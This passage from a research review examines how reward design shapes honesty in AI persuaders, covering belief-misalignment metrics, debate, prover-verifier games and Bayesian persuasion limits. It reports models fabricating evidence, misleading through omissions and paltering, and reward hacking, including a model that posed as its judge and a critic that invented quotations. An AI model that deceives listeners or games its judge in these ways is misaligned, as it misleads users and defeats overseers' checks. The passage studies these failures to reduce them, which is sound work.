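The courtroom experiments by Wei and colleagues came closest to a test. Their penalty applied to 11 misaligned strategies but not to the other 31, which they class as aligned. The aligned strategies include storytelling, compliments, shared values and appeals to positive and negative emotions, including guilt, fear and anger. A persuader subject to this penalty could therefore avoid it by replacing a forged document with a frightening story, as long as the story invented no evidence.

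However, the published training curves cover only the misaligned strategies, so they can't show whether this happened. The researchers could easily have collected this information, because they had already used their auditor to check for all 42 strategies in their prompting experiment. In that experiment, logical appeals were also associated with larger changes in belief, so a persuader that gave up fabrication would not have to turn to emotion.

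The juror was instructed to discount rhetoric, which probably made switching from evidence to stories, emotion and moral appeals less useful than it would be with voters. In the campaign messages that El and Zou studied, training on audience approval made populist rhetoric more common in both models. That training had no factuality reward, so the result shows that training can shift rhetoric, but not that penalizing falsehood causes the shift.

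A direct test would be to train the same persuader with and without a factuality reward and compare how often it uses each strategy at every stage. Counting the relevant claims in each message would help explain any rise in accuracy. If accuracy rose while their number stayed the same, the persuader would be using better facts. If their number fell and emotional appeals increased, it would be avoiding the checker.

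### Whether emotional persuasion is a failure

The classification by Wei and colleagues reflects the common argument that emotional appeals can be honest. Facts alone can't settle whether a town should lower its speed limit, because people also have to decide how much a child's safety matters compared with a minute of driving time. A story about an injured child can help a reader understand what 28 serious injuries mean. A persuader that never mentioned fear or fairness would leave out part of what the decision is about.

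Critics can reply that a listener has no good way to check an emotional appeal. A true story may describe a very unusual case and cause far more fear than the danger warrants. Compliments raise a similar problem. The invented message calls the reader a good neighbour who already slows down, but the model has no information about how the reader drives. A human campaigner could make the same empty remark, but training would lead the model to repeat it to everyone if it raised the persuasion reward.

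Some entries on the aligned list are also hard to defend, including priming, which Wei and colleagues describe as often unconscious, and pressuring someone by limiting their time to decide. A persuader that replaced threats with time pressure would score as better aligned, although a listener might feel just as manipulated.

Banning emotional appeals would therefore remove honest ones, while ignoring them would leave room for manipulation. It would be more useful to check whether the emotion fits the facts. The paired test for evasive vagueness could be adapted for this by giving the model two versions of a case, one with 40 serious injuries a year and the other with two. If both messages were equally frightening, the fear would not depend on the danger. A judge would have to rate how frightening each message is. Language models may be good enough for this, since GPT-5.2's ratings in the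 American study correlated with a research assistant's on all ten strategies, though less strongly on some.

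## Rewarding accurate beliefs instead of accurate claims

A factuality reward scores only the claims in a message, so a model can mislead listeners through omissions, vague claims or emotional appeals without being penalized. A developer could instead score how accurate the listener's beliefs are when the conversation ends. The penalty for a false impression would then be the same whether it came from a lie, an omission or a friendly tone.

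### Measuring false beliefs

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, proposed a measure of this kind, which they call belief misalignment. It needs a list of *k* facts whose truth the researchers already know:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} |\phi_i - b_i^{\text{end}}| - \sum_{i=1}^{k} |\phi_i - b_i^{\text{start}}|\right)$$

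Here φ<sub>i</sub> is 1 if statement *i* is true and 0 if it is false, *b*<sub>i</sub> is the listener's belief in it, from 0 to 1, and *n* is the number of messages the persuader sends. The first sum is the listener's total error at the end, and the second is the total error at the start. A positive score means the conversation moved the listener away from the truth.

The theory assumes a naive listener, who trusts any stated fact with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05, a buyer who was undecided about whether a house has a garage becomes 95% sure that it does once the seller says so. In the experiments, a language model reads the conversation and estimates the listener's beliefs, so hints and tone can also affect the estimate.

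In one of the study's tasks, a seller wants a buyer to visit a house. The house has a garage and a basement, but it isn't big, the neighbourhood isn't quiet and there is no backyard. Suppose the buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 for each of the five features, a total error of 2.5, and the seller sends one message. The beliefs in this table are invented.

| Seller's message | Claim accuracy | Total belief change | Final error | Belief misalignment |
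|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions only the garage and basement | 100% | 1.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| The same, in a warm tone that lifts the other three beliefs to 0.8 | 100% | 1.9 | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| Mentions the garage and basement and invents a backyard | 67% | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Describes all five features correctly | 100% | 2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |

A penalty for false claims is the same for all three truthful messages. A penalty for belief change, such as one based on an earlier measure called deceptive regret, is largest for full disclosure because the buyer learns the most from it. Only the last two columns rank full disclosure first. They also rank the warm message below the outright lie, because the lie misleads the buyer about one feature and the warm tone about three.

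All four scores are negative because the buyer knew nothing at the start, so a negative score doesn't prove that a seller was honest. Subtracting the initial error doesn't affect training when all the drafts in a group address the same listener. It does affect reported scores, because a persuader gets no penalty for leaving an existing false belief uncorrected.

If a developer used the formula unchanged as a penalty, a misleading seller could lower its penalty by sending more messages, because the formula divides by the number of messages. A seller who adds 1.0 to the buyer's error scores 0.5 over two messages but only 0.1 over ten.

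### Agreement with human judgement

Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models on four tasks:

- The seller invites a buyer to the house.
- A nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy. Wei and colleagues later reused this task and the house task to test their courtroom persuaders.
- A charity worker asks someone to donate part of a $2 bonus.
- Two negotiators divide books, hats and balls, each knowing only what the items are worth to them.

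Twenty people rated how deceptive the persuader was in 60 of the conversations, 15 from each task. The table shows how closely each measure followed their ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret (size of belief change) | 0.738 |
| Share of messages a judge model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of messages a judge model calls false | 0.609 |
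| Judge model's rating of deceptiveness, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

With 60 conversations, the lead over deceptive regret could easily be due to chance. The gap between belief misalignment and the count of false messages is more convincing.

A count of falsehoods can miss deception. In one example, a customer wanted a laptop with a touchscreen. The laptop on offer didn't have one, but instead of saying so, the sales agent praised its "vibrant, responsive panel". By the end, the customer wrongly believed that the laptop had a touchscreen, had long battery life and was light. The judge model flagged no message as deceptive, but belief misalignment was 0.6.

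The belief estimates can also be wrong. In a published charity conversation, the worker never corrected the donor's false beliefs that the charity had a passionate team and had already helped 100 children. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the conversation's misalignment score of 0.25 to these omissions. But the donor held both beliefs from the start, so they added nothing to the score. The whole score came from two errors in the final estimate, which had the donor believing that the charity had high administrative costs and wasn't planning a community kitchen. Both beliefs make the charity look worse, and the worker had spent most of the conversation describing the kitchen. The score matched the researchers' view that the worker was deceptive, but apparently because of these estimation errors rather than the worker's omissions.

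The estimates are also coarse. In the published examples, each belief is either 0 or 1, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 might count as a complete change or as no change. Reading the listener model's internal probabilities, as Liu and colleagues did for their persuasion reward, would give finer estimates.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that models deceived in about 26% of turns under ordinary prompts. This matches the average share of messages that the judge model labeled deceptive. That share ranged from 12% in the nutrition task to 40% in the bargaining task. The tasks rank differently on belief misalignment. Bargaining had the lowest average score of the four and charity the highest, although the judge labeled only 17% of the charity messages deceptive.

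Telling models to be truthful did not reliably reduce misalignment. In the house-viewing task, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's misalignment from 0.42 to 0.30 but raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's from 0.68 to 0.75. Ordinary assistant training also had mixed effects. It cut the smaller Llama model's misalignment on nutrition from 0.44 to 0.13 but raised the larger one's on house viewings from 0.20 to 0.67.

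### What training did to task success

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the house task, using several methods and rewards. KTO, one of the methods, learns from answers labelled good or bad. Lower misalignment is better, and both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard assistant version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of sample conversations | 0.52 | 0.37 |
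| Imitation of a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarding task success only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, rewarding accurate beliefs only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, rewarding both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, rewarding accurate beliefs | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO cut misalignment by 77.6% compared with the standard assistant. Task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. Abdulhai and colleagues say this is not a significant sacrifice, but it would probably matter to a company that depends on viewings.

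The honesty reward may not have caused the loss, however. The model trained only for task success also ended at 0.40, below the standard assistant's starting score. That training should have raised the score, so the training itself had a problem, and the experiment can't show how much rewarding accurate beliefs reduces task success. The KTO version that rewarded both goals is the closest to joint training, and it did about as well as the one that rewarded accurate beliefs alone.

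Imitating a filtered set of conversations, without reinforcement learning, gave the best trade-off in the table. It halved the standard assistant's misalignment and lowered task reward by only 0.01, which suggests that much of the assistant's deception was not helping it succeed.

Task reward is also only a rough measure of persuasion. It averaged 0.53 across the study's house conversations, but only 19% of them ended in agreement. The final evaluation used the same belief measure as training, and the study reports no human ratings of the trained models' conversations.

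### An opponent who answers back

Measuring belief misalignment requires the developer to know the truth in advance. Debate is meant to reward accuracy without that knowledge. Two models argue for opposing answers, and each is rewarded for convincing a judge, who plays the listener's part. A false claim is risky because the opponent can expose it.

Listeners often need that help. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when listeners had little confidence in their initial answers, language models were as persuasive arguing for false answers as for true ones. People who were confident in the true answer were better at resisting arguments for a false one. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the initial answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

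Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about short stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. In a comparison called consultancy, a single model argued for one of two possible answers, and the answer it argued for was wrong half the time.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
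| Language model | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive, mainly by having them draft up to 16 arguments and using the one that a preference model rated most convincing. This made the model judge more accurate when the models debated each other, but less accurate when a single model advised it. The usual persuasion reward resembles the single-adviser case, because no opponent rebuts the model's arguments.

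*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) extended the result from selecting arguments to training the debaters, after earlier attempts had produced no significant improvement.

Later experiments tested judges without relying on a hidden story. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser produced no improvement (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Even with debate, a reward based on one person's verdict would have gone to the wrong side in about 42% of cases. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

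Model judges gave mixed results in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the second change was not statistically significant. Since a developer would need a model judge for most training, this inconsistency matters more than the result with people.

### Training against a fixed judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, provide the clearest evidence on how an opponent affects reinforcement learning. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share that accepted it. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

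Without an opponent, the model learned to persuade the judge instead of solving the problems. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. It began inserting comments in which it posed as the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

The researchers then added a critic, which earned more when the judge rejected the solution. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7% and held through many more training steps. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. When training a persuader, the stability may matter more than the extra two points, because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

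In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every time because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain subtle errors. The critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack nearly all of them because its reward encouraged this. Against a weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Letting the first model reply reduced the damage.

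Another experiment came close to rewarding a model for accurate beliefs. The researchers used the correct answers to reward the critic whenever the judge reached the right verdict, whether the critic had to defend the solution or attack it. The critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded the critic for its own correct verdicts instead, it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. The hard part was therefore convincing the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or noisy.

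Not every version of debate has worked in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on a version in which one model argues and another estimates how likely the first model's claims are to be true. They report misaligned incentives even though they designed the rewards to match the theory.

### A listener who can check

An opponent helps only if the judge has some way to decide who is right. In the story experiments, a program marked quotations that matched the text, and the judge had instructions to trust only those. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which it was right. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) similarly reports that model judges were generally good at spotting manipulation on factual questions but failed when they couldn't see the source documents.

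*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a judge decide whether another model's answers to coding and logic problems are correct. Adding a critic improved a balanced accuracy score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and had no clear effect in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers and the judge checked its objections. In the other two pairings, judges tended to summarize the objections without checking them.

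Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. Their false approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and a single critique achieved most of this drop without any further rounds. This matters for training because each false approval rewards a misleading argument. The conditions are still a hypothesis, though, because the study had only five pairings. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an update by the same researchers, added mathematics problems and concluded that the judge needs a minimum level of ability.

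Another approach is to train the listener alongside the persuader. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a helpful model wrote correct solutions that a verifier could check, while a "sneaky" model wrote convincing solutions with subtle errors. Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the sneaky model needed more and more training to find errors that fooled it. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues did not train the judge in their debate experiments on its mistakes.

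Training one model to be both correct and easy to check can reduce its accuracy, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions to make them easier to verify. The rewritten solutions appeared easier to follow and no less accurate, but no human study has confirmed this yet.

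A similar split might suit persuasion. One model could establish the facts, and a second could use them to argue the case. The persuasion reward would then not affect what the first model reports, although the second could still choose which facts to leave out.

### Where rewards for accurate beliefs fail

A belief reward covers only the facts that the developer chooses to check. In the house task, a seller could leave the buyer with accurate beliefs about all five features and still hide a leaking roof. For the speed-limit message, a developer could check whether readers know that injuries fell from 40 to 28 and that the figures cover only two years, but couldn't score the accuracy of their opinion on whether their own town should make the same change.

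The score also depends on how the listener reasons, because an omission that misleads a trusting buyer may not mislead a sceptical one. Cheng and colleagues argue that no single model of how people update their beliefs can guarantee the best strategy in every persuasion problem, so a persuader trained on one kind of listener could easily misinform another.

A belief reward can even favour lying. Suppose injuries in Fenbridge fell by 30%, but a wary reader halves every figure in an advertisement. The persuader would have to claim a fall of 60% for this reader to believe the true figure. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a small house with many bedrooms. If the seller falsely calls it big, the buyer may form a more accurate belief about the number of bedrooms. Adding a penalty for false claims would discourage such lies.

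A persuader could also learn to exploit the listener model. It might put the house's faults in a dense final paragraph, which a language model would read in full but many people would skip. It might also state what the buyer now understands, much as the mathematics model learned to pose as the judge. No experiment has tested these tactics under a belief reward.

The conflict is sharpest when the position itself is false. Suppose the persuader earns 1 for each unit of belief it adds and loses λ because that belief is wrong. Its total reward is

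$$r = (1-\lambda)\,(b^{\text{end}} - b^{\text{start}})$$

Setting λ to 0.5 halves every reward, but the most persuasive draft still scores highest. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so the advantages are the same as without a penalty. Once λ exceeds 1, the advantages change sign and training teaches the persuader to argue against its own side, so no value of λ produces moderate persuasion towards a false conclusion.

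If the position is true, the second reward adds nothing because it matches the first. A belief reward can therefore improve the balance between persuasion and accuracy only when it covers facts other than the conclusion, such as the features of a house that the seller wants someone to visit.

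## How the evidence for a position limits honest persuasion

A persuader usually has plenty of honest material when arguing for a true position but soon runs short when arguing for a false one. The shape of the Pareto frontier between persuasion and accuracy therefore depends on evidential support, meaning how strongly the available true evidence favours the position. A single frontier for a model is an average over the positions the researchers chose.

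### The prosecutor's ceiling

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how far a persuader can move a fully rational listener without lying. In their example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants every defendant convicted. He decides how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which tests to order, but must report the result in full.

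If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. His best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| Defendants | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
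| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the defendant is guilty half the time, so the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions. She gains nothing from the investigation, because she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

No investigation can produce more than 60 convictions. A rational listener's belief can rise or fall after each result, but its average over all possible results must equal the belief she started with. Here, 60% of results leave her at 50% and the rest leave her at 0%, which averages to 30%. Suppose she convicts a share *q* of defendants and needs a belief of at least *t* to do so. Those cases alone contribute at least *qt* to the average, so with a starting belief of μ₀,

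$$q\,t \le \mu_0, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad q \le \frac{\mu_0}{t}$$

With μ₀ = 0.3 and *t* = 0.5, the ceiling is 60%.

The judge's average belief in guilt stays at 30% only when guilty and innocent defendants are counted together. Under the prosecutor's best investigation, the judge's belief about a guilty defendant always rises from 30% to 50%. For an innocent defendant, it rises to 50% three times in seven and falls to 0% otherwise, which averages 21%. Among 100 defendants, the 20-point gain for the 30 who are guilty cancels the loss of about 8.6 points for the 70 who are innocent. On average, evidence moves a rational listener towards true positions and away from false ones, whichever side the persuader is on.

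A persuader rewarded for average belief change would therefore average zero reward across its cases if its listener were rational and started with a correct belief. The prosecutor gains only because the judge has a threshold for convicting. He can move some innocent defendants just over it, and it doesn't hurt him when her belief that the others are guilty drops to zero, since she would have acquitted them anyway.

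The ceiling would hold even if the prosecutor lied, provided the judge knew how often he did, because she would discount his reports accordingly. It fails when the listener is mistaken about how the persuader decides what to say. Kamenica and Gentzkow exclude this by assuming that the judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose and that the prosecutor can't conceal or distort the result. A language model usually has the evidence before it selects what to mention, and its listeners rarely know how it selects.

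### A juror far above the ceiling

The stubborn juror in the courtroom experiments starts with a 10% belief in guilt. If it were rational and 10% of the defendants were guilty, a prosecutor could raise its belief to 50% in at most 20% of trials, and its average final belief would still be 10%. Wei and colleagues' persuaders, trained only to change the juror's belief, raised the average to about 96%.

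Much of this gap must come from something other than fabrication learned in training, so it is a poor measure of dishonesty. Every version of the persuaders was far above the ceiling. They brought the juror to an average of 59% and 47% before any training, and the penalized ones ended between 57% and 74%.

One explanation is that the starting belief was wrong. The 10% came from the juror's instructions, not from an estimate of how many of these defendants were guilty. Wei and colleagues also ran the trials with a neutral juror that started at 50%, and at most one of the two figures can be right. Conviction rates alone aren't enough to work out the correct figure either. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) describes a prosecutor who knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants. If that court convicts at a belief of 50% or more, the averaging rule allows the true rate of guilt to be anywhere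 from 20% to 70%.

If most of the defendants were guilty, honest evidence should have raised the juror's average belief well above 10%. But a juror whose initial belief is too low, and who otherwise reasons correctly, will end on average no higher than the true rate of guilt. Honest evidence could therefore raise the average to 96% only if at least 96% of the defendants were guilty, which seems too high for court records that include acquittals.

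The other explanation is that the juror did not reason rationally. Cheng and colleagues draw on a theorem by Geoffroy De Clippel and Xu Zhang, which extends the prosecutor's problem to listeners who distort the rational answer in a consistent way. The table applies the theorem to a juror who correctly starts at a 10% chance of guilt and convicts at 50%, using the updating formulas from the work on simulated listeners.

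| How the juror updates | Rational belief needed for a conviction | Highest conviction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 50% | 20% |
| Stops halfway between the old belief and the rational one | 90% | 11% |
| Gives evidence too little weight (β = 0.5) | 90% | 11% |
| Gives evidence too much weight (β = 1.5) | 32% | 31% |
| Gives the old belief too little weight (α = 0.5) | 25% | 40% |

A juror who neglects its starting belief is twice as easy to convince as a rational one, but still acquits in at least 60% of trials. These distortions alone can't explain an average belief of 96%.

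All the jurors in the table know how strong each piece of evidence is. The simulated juror did not, because it was instructed to take the prosecutor's evidence as true. It may also have counted the same evidence more than once, which Cheng and colleagues call correlation neglect. Suppose a piece of testimony is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent. Hearing it once should raise a juror's belief in guilt from 10% to 31%. A juror who hears it in three different wordings and treats each as new evidence will end at 88%, even though the prosecutor has said nothing false.

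Instructions don't reliably fix such errors. The order effects that Cheng and colleagues found persisted even when the prompts told the jurors to follow Bayes' rule. Wei and colleagues gave their juror the same instruction, but say that their analysis doesn't depend on the juror obeying it.

The gap therefore shows that the juror was not a rational listener with a correct starting belief, but not how much of the persuasion came from false claims. A better reference point would be the same juror's belief after reading the complete list of real evidence without hearing the prosecutor. Any increase beyond that would come from selection, emphasis, repetition or invention.

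### When the true facts run out

A small model shows how evidential support shapes the frontier. Suppose each supporting claim that the listener accepts multiplies the odds of the position being true by the same factor. On the scale of log-odds, each claim then adds a fixed amount *d*, so after *n* claims the belief *b*<sub>n</sub> satisfies

$$\ln\frac{b_n}{1-b_n} = \ln\frac{b_0}{1-b_0} + n\,d$$

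In the next table, the listener starts at 50% and each claim multiplies the odds by 1.5 (*d* is about 0.41). The table compares positions with six, three and one true supporting facts. Once the persuader has used all the true facts, it invents further claims, and the listener can't tell them from the true ones.

| Claims in the message | Listener's belief | Accuracy with six true facts | Accuracy with three | Accuracy with one |
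|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 69% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 77% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 84% | 100% | 75% | 25% |
| 6 | 92% | 100% | 50% | 17% |

Each accuracy column, plotted against the belief column, shows the frontier for one position. A persuader can raise belief without losing accuracy until it has used all the facts that support the position, after which accuracy falls quickly. An honest persuader can raise belief by 42 points for the best-supported position but only 10 for the weakest.

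As in the courtroom, a fixed penalty deters fabrication least where the evidence is weakest. Once the persuader has used all its true facts, one invented claim would add 2.5 points for the position with six facts, 6.4 for the one with three and 9.2 for the one with a single fact. A penalty of 8 points per false claim would stop fabrication for the first two positions, but an invented claim would still raise the score for the third.

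Real facts vary in strength, and a persuader would probably use the strongest first, so real frontiers should bend earlier and more gradually. Researchers could check this with the Old Bailey data. Cheng and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how strongly each item of evidence supports either side. Thirty-five reviewers then checked 435 of the items and adjusted 229 of them. For the prosecution's side, the original ratings correlated at about 0.65 with the adjusted ones. Researchers could use such ratings to sort trials by strength of evidence and see whether penalized persuaders still fabricate mainly in the weak ones.

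Honest persuasion is limited by the facts a model can find, which may be fewer than the facts that exist. This may have been true for the models that argued for right-wing candidates. A search tool could help a model find more of the existing facts, but it can't produce true evidence that doesn't exist.

### Arguing for and against the same theory

The best evidence that frontiers differ by position comes from experiments with human participants. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for and against conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100, and only those with ratings between 25 and 75 continued. They then talked with a model randomly assigned to promote or debunk the theory,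 and rated the theory again afterward. A separate fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the models promoting them nearly always argued the side with weaker evidence.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained to stop refusing harmful requests, and the second used the standard version. In both, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. The third also used the standard version, but the prompt told it to be as persuasive as possible using only accurate arguments. The accuracy columns show the average rating, from 0 to 100, that a language model with web search gave to claims supporting the assigned side.

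| Model | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking | Accuracy when promoting | Accuracy when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 65.0 | 77.2 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 67.5 | 87.0 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 85.6 | 89.9 |

When GPT-4o could invent evidence, it moved people about equally far whether it was promoting or debunking. The accuracy instruction cut the promoting effect by about 60%, but the debunking effect fell by only 1.9 points, a drop that could easily be chance.

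The model in which the supply of facts is limited predicts this pattern. The debunkers' claims were already fairly accurate, so they had few false ones to give up. The promoters had relied much more on false claims. The share of their claims rated clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the promoters lost most of their effect.

The comparison between promoting and debunking is strong because the researchers randomly assigned participants to one or the other. The comparison between the second and third experiments is weaker because the researchers recruited the two groups separately, and participants in the third were about eleven years younger on average. Age probably made little difference, since it was not reliably linked to how much people changed their views. The researchers also did not preregister the third experiment, so they describe its results as exploratory.

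Even when models could lie, debunking had one advantage over promoting, which was that it produced large changes in belief more often. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promoting. People may need strong evidence to abandon a view, though weak evidence is enough to make them slightly more suspicious.

### Refusals and weaker arguments

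A promoting effect can shrink because the model argues less well or because it won't argue for the theory at all. To check this, Costello and colleagues had a language model judge whether each conversation tried to persuade the participant in the assigned direction. Under the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o did so in 85.2% of promoting conversations, compared with 97% before. In the rest, it often began with accurate facts and ended by arguing against the theory. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points.

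When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, its effect was about 7.6 points, or 64% of the standard model's. By a rough calculation from these figures, weaker arguments account for 4.3 of the 7.3 lost points, and conversations in which the model changed sides account for the other 3. Costello and colleagues put more emphasis on the model changing sides. The split is uncertain because GPT-4o probably abandoned the theories with the least support, which would make the remaining conversations easier to win.

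For a fairer comparison, the researchers matched the conversations in which GPT-4o agreed to promote a theory with debunking conversations in which it would also have agreed to promote the theory. Debunking was still more effective, but only by 3.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 6.1. The advantage of the truth is therefore much less certain once refusals are accounted for.

In joint training, a persuasion reward would discourage the model from changing sides. A conversation that lowers belief by 14.4 points would earn a very low score, and GRPO would favour drafts that kept promoting the theory with whatever true material supported it. A developer who wants a persuader to abandon false positions would have to reward it for doing so.

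The fourth experiment tested newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results when they were prompted to promote the theory.

| Model | Conversations that promoted the theory | Change in belief | Claims rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

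GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, so its low rate of false claims is weak evidence of how accurately a model can promote them. Among the three models that complied, the most persuasive was also the least inaccurate, which puts the other two, Grok and Gemini, inside the frontier on these figures. The estimates overlap, but they provide no evidence that inventing as much as Grok and Gemini did makes a model more persuasive.

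### Misleading with true statements

GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points when nearly all its claims were accurate. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which can involve stressing suspicious details, leaving out the context that explains them, or placing two true facts side by side so that the listener infers a connection.

The researchers also looked at the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims. These raised belief by 10.7 points with the unguarded model, 11.5 with the standard one and 5.1 under the accuracy instruction. The standard model's figure is almost the same as its average across all promoting conversations. But the researchers did not control what made some conversations more accurate than others. The theories included the laboratory origin of COVID-19, which has a stronger case than a faked Moon landing, so the accurate conversations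 may have concerned better-supported theories. The result shows that promoters don't need many false claims to persuade, but accuracy may still make them less persuasive on a given theory.

An Old Bailey trial from 1800 shows how a selective account can mislead without being false. Ann Griffiths testified that George Gowens had knocked her down and torn a banknote from her hand. A neighbour confirmed the attack and had seen a piece of paper in her hand. A prosecutor could stop there without saying anything false. But the court also heard that a witness had seen Griffiths throw a piece of brick at Gowens's head, that Gowens had reported her to the authorities first, with his head badly cut, and that she had been too drunk to attend the first hearing. The jury acquitted him.

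The log-odds model can quantify this. Suppose a case has ten equally strong facts, three for the position and seven against it. A listener who starts at 50% and hears all ten should end at 16%. One who hears only the three favourable facts, and takes them for a fair sample, will end at 77%. Claim accuracy is 100% in both cases. A rational listener who knew that the persuader omitted every unfavourable fact would discount what it said, and the averaging rule would hold. But a persuader can exceed the ceiling with true claims alone if the listener trusts it to present a fair sample.

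Costello and colleagues distinguish the local truth of individual claims from the global truth of the conclusion they support. A factuality reward that checks each claim separately measures only local truth, so the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy for a false position will look better than it would if accuracy were measured by listeners' beliefs.

Paltering may also be harder to undo. After the promoting conversations, the participants had a second conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In the second experiment, this lowered belief by 15.4 points, to slightly below where it had started. A palterer leaves few false claims to rebut, so a correction would have to supply the missing context.

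All of these results come from prompting, and GPT-4o received no reward when a misleading selection worked. Training jointly on persuasion and claim accuracy would supply that reward, so a trained persuader using accurate claims to argue for a false position could achieve more than the 7.6 points that GPT-4o achieved when it cooperated.

### Positions that are neither true nor false

The prosecutor's ceiling exists because each defendant is either guilty or innocent. Cheng and You applied Bayesian persuasion to contested claims by assuming that a true state exists and that the listener loses something when its stance doesn't match that state. These assumptions are convenient for training, but a question of value, such as whether your town should lower its speed limit, has no true state. There is therefore no true rate to compare with the listener's starting belief, so the theory gives no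 ceiling.

Evidence can still restrict honest persuasion on the factual part of a question that also depends on values. Suppose two readers both believe that the lower speed limit in Fenbridge prevents 12 serious injuries a year. One thinks a slower journey is worthwhile if it prevents at least 5, and the other only if it prevents at least 20. They disagree about the policy, and neither is mistaken. A persuader could try to win over the second reader by arguing that the speed limit prevents at least 20 injuries, but the evidence restricts what it can honestly claim. It could also argue that injuries should count for more, which no fact-check would restrict. The fact-checking by Costello and colleagues left out political value judgements for the same reason.

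Both sides of a value question may have many true facts to use, in which case requiring accuracy would make neither side much less persuasive. But the facts available to each side also depend on what people have measured. For example, towns record injuries, but few record how much drivers resent being told to slow down. A persuader arguing for a lower speed limit could therefore draw on more checkable evidence than its opponent, even if the opponent's concerns were just as legitimate. This could be an advantage, since the fact-heavy prompt persuaded best in the British experiments.

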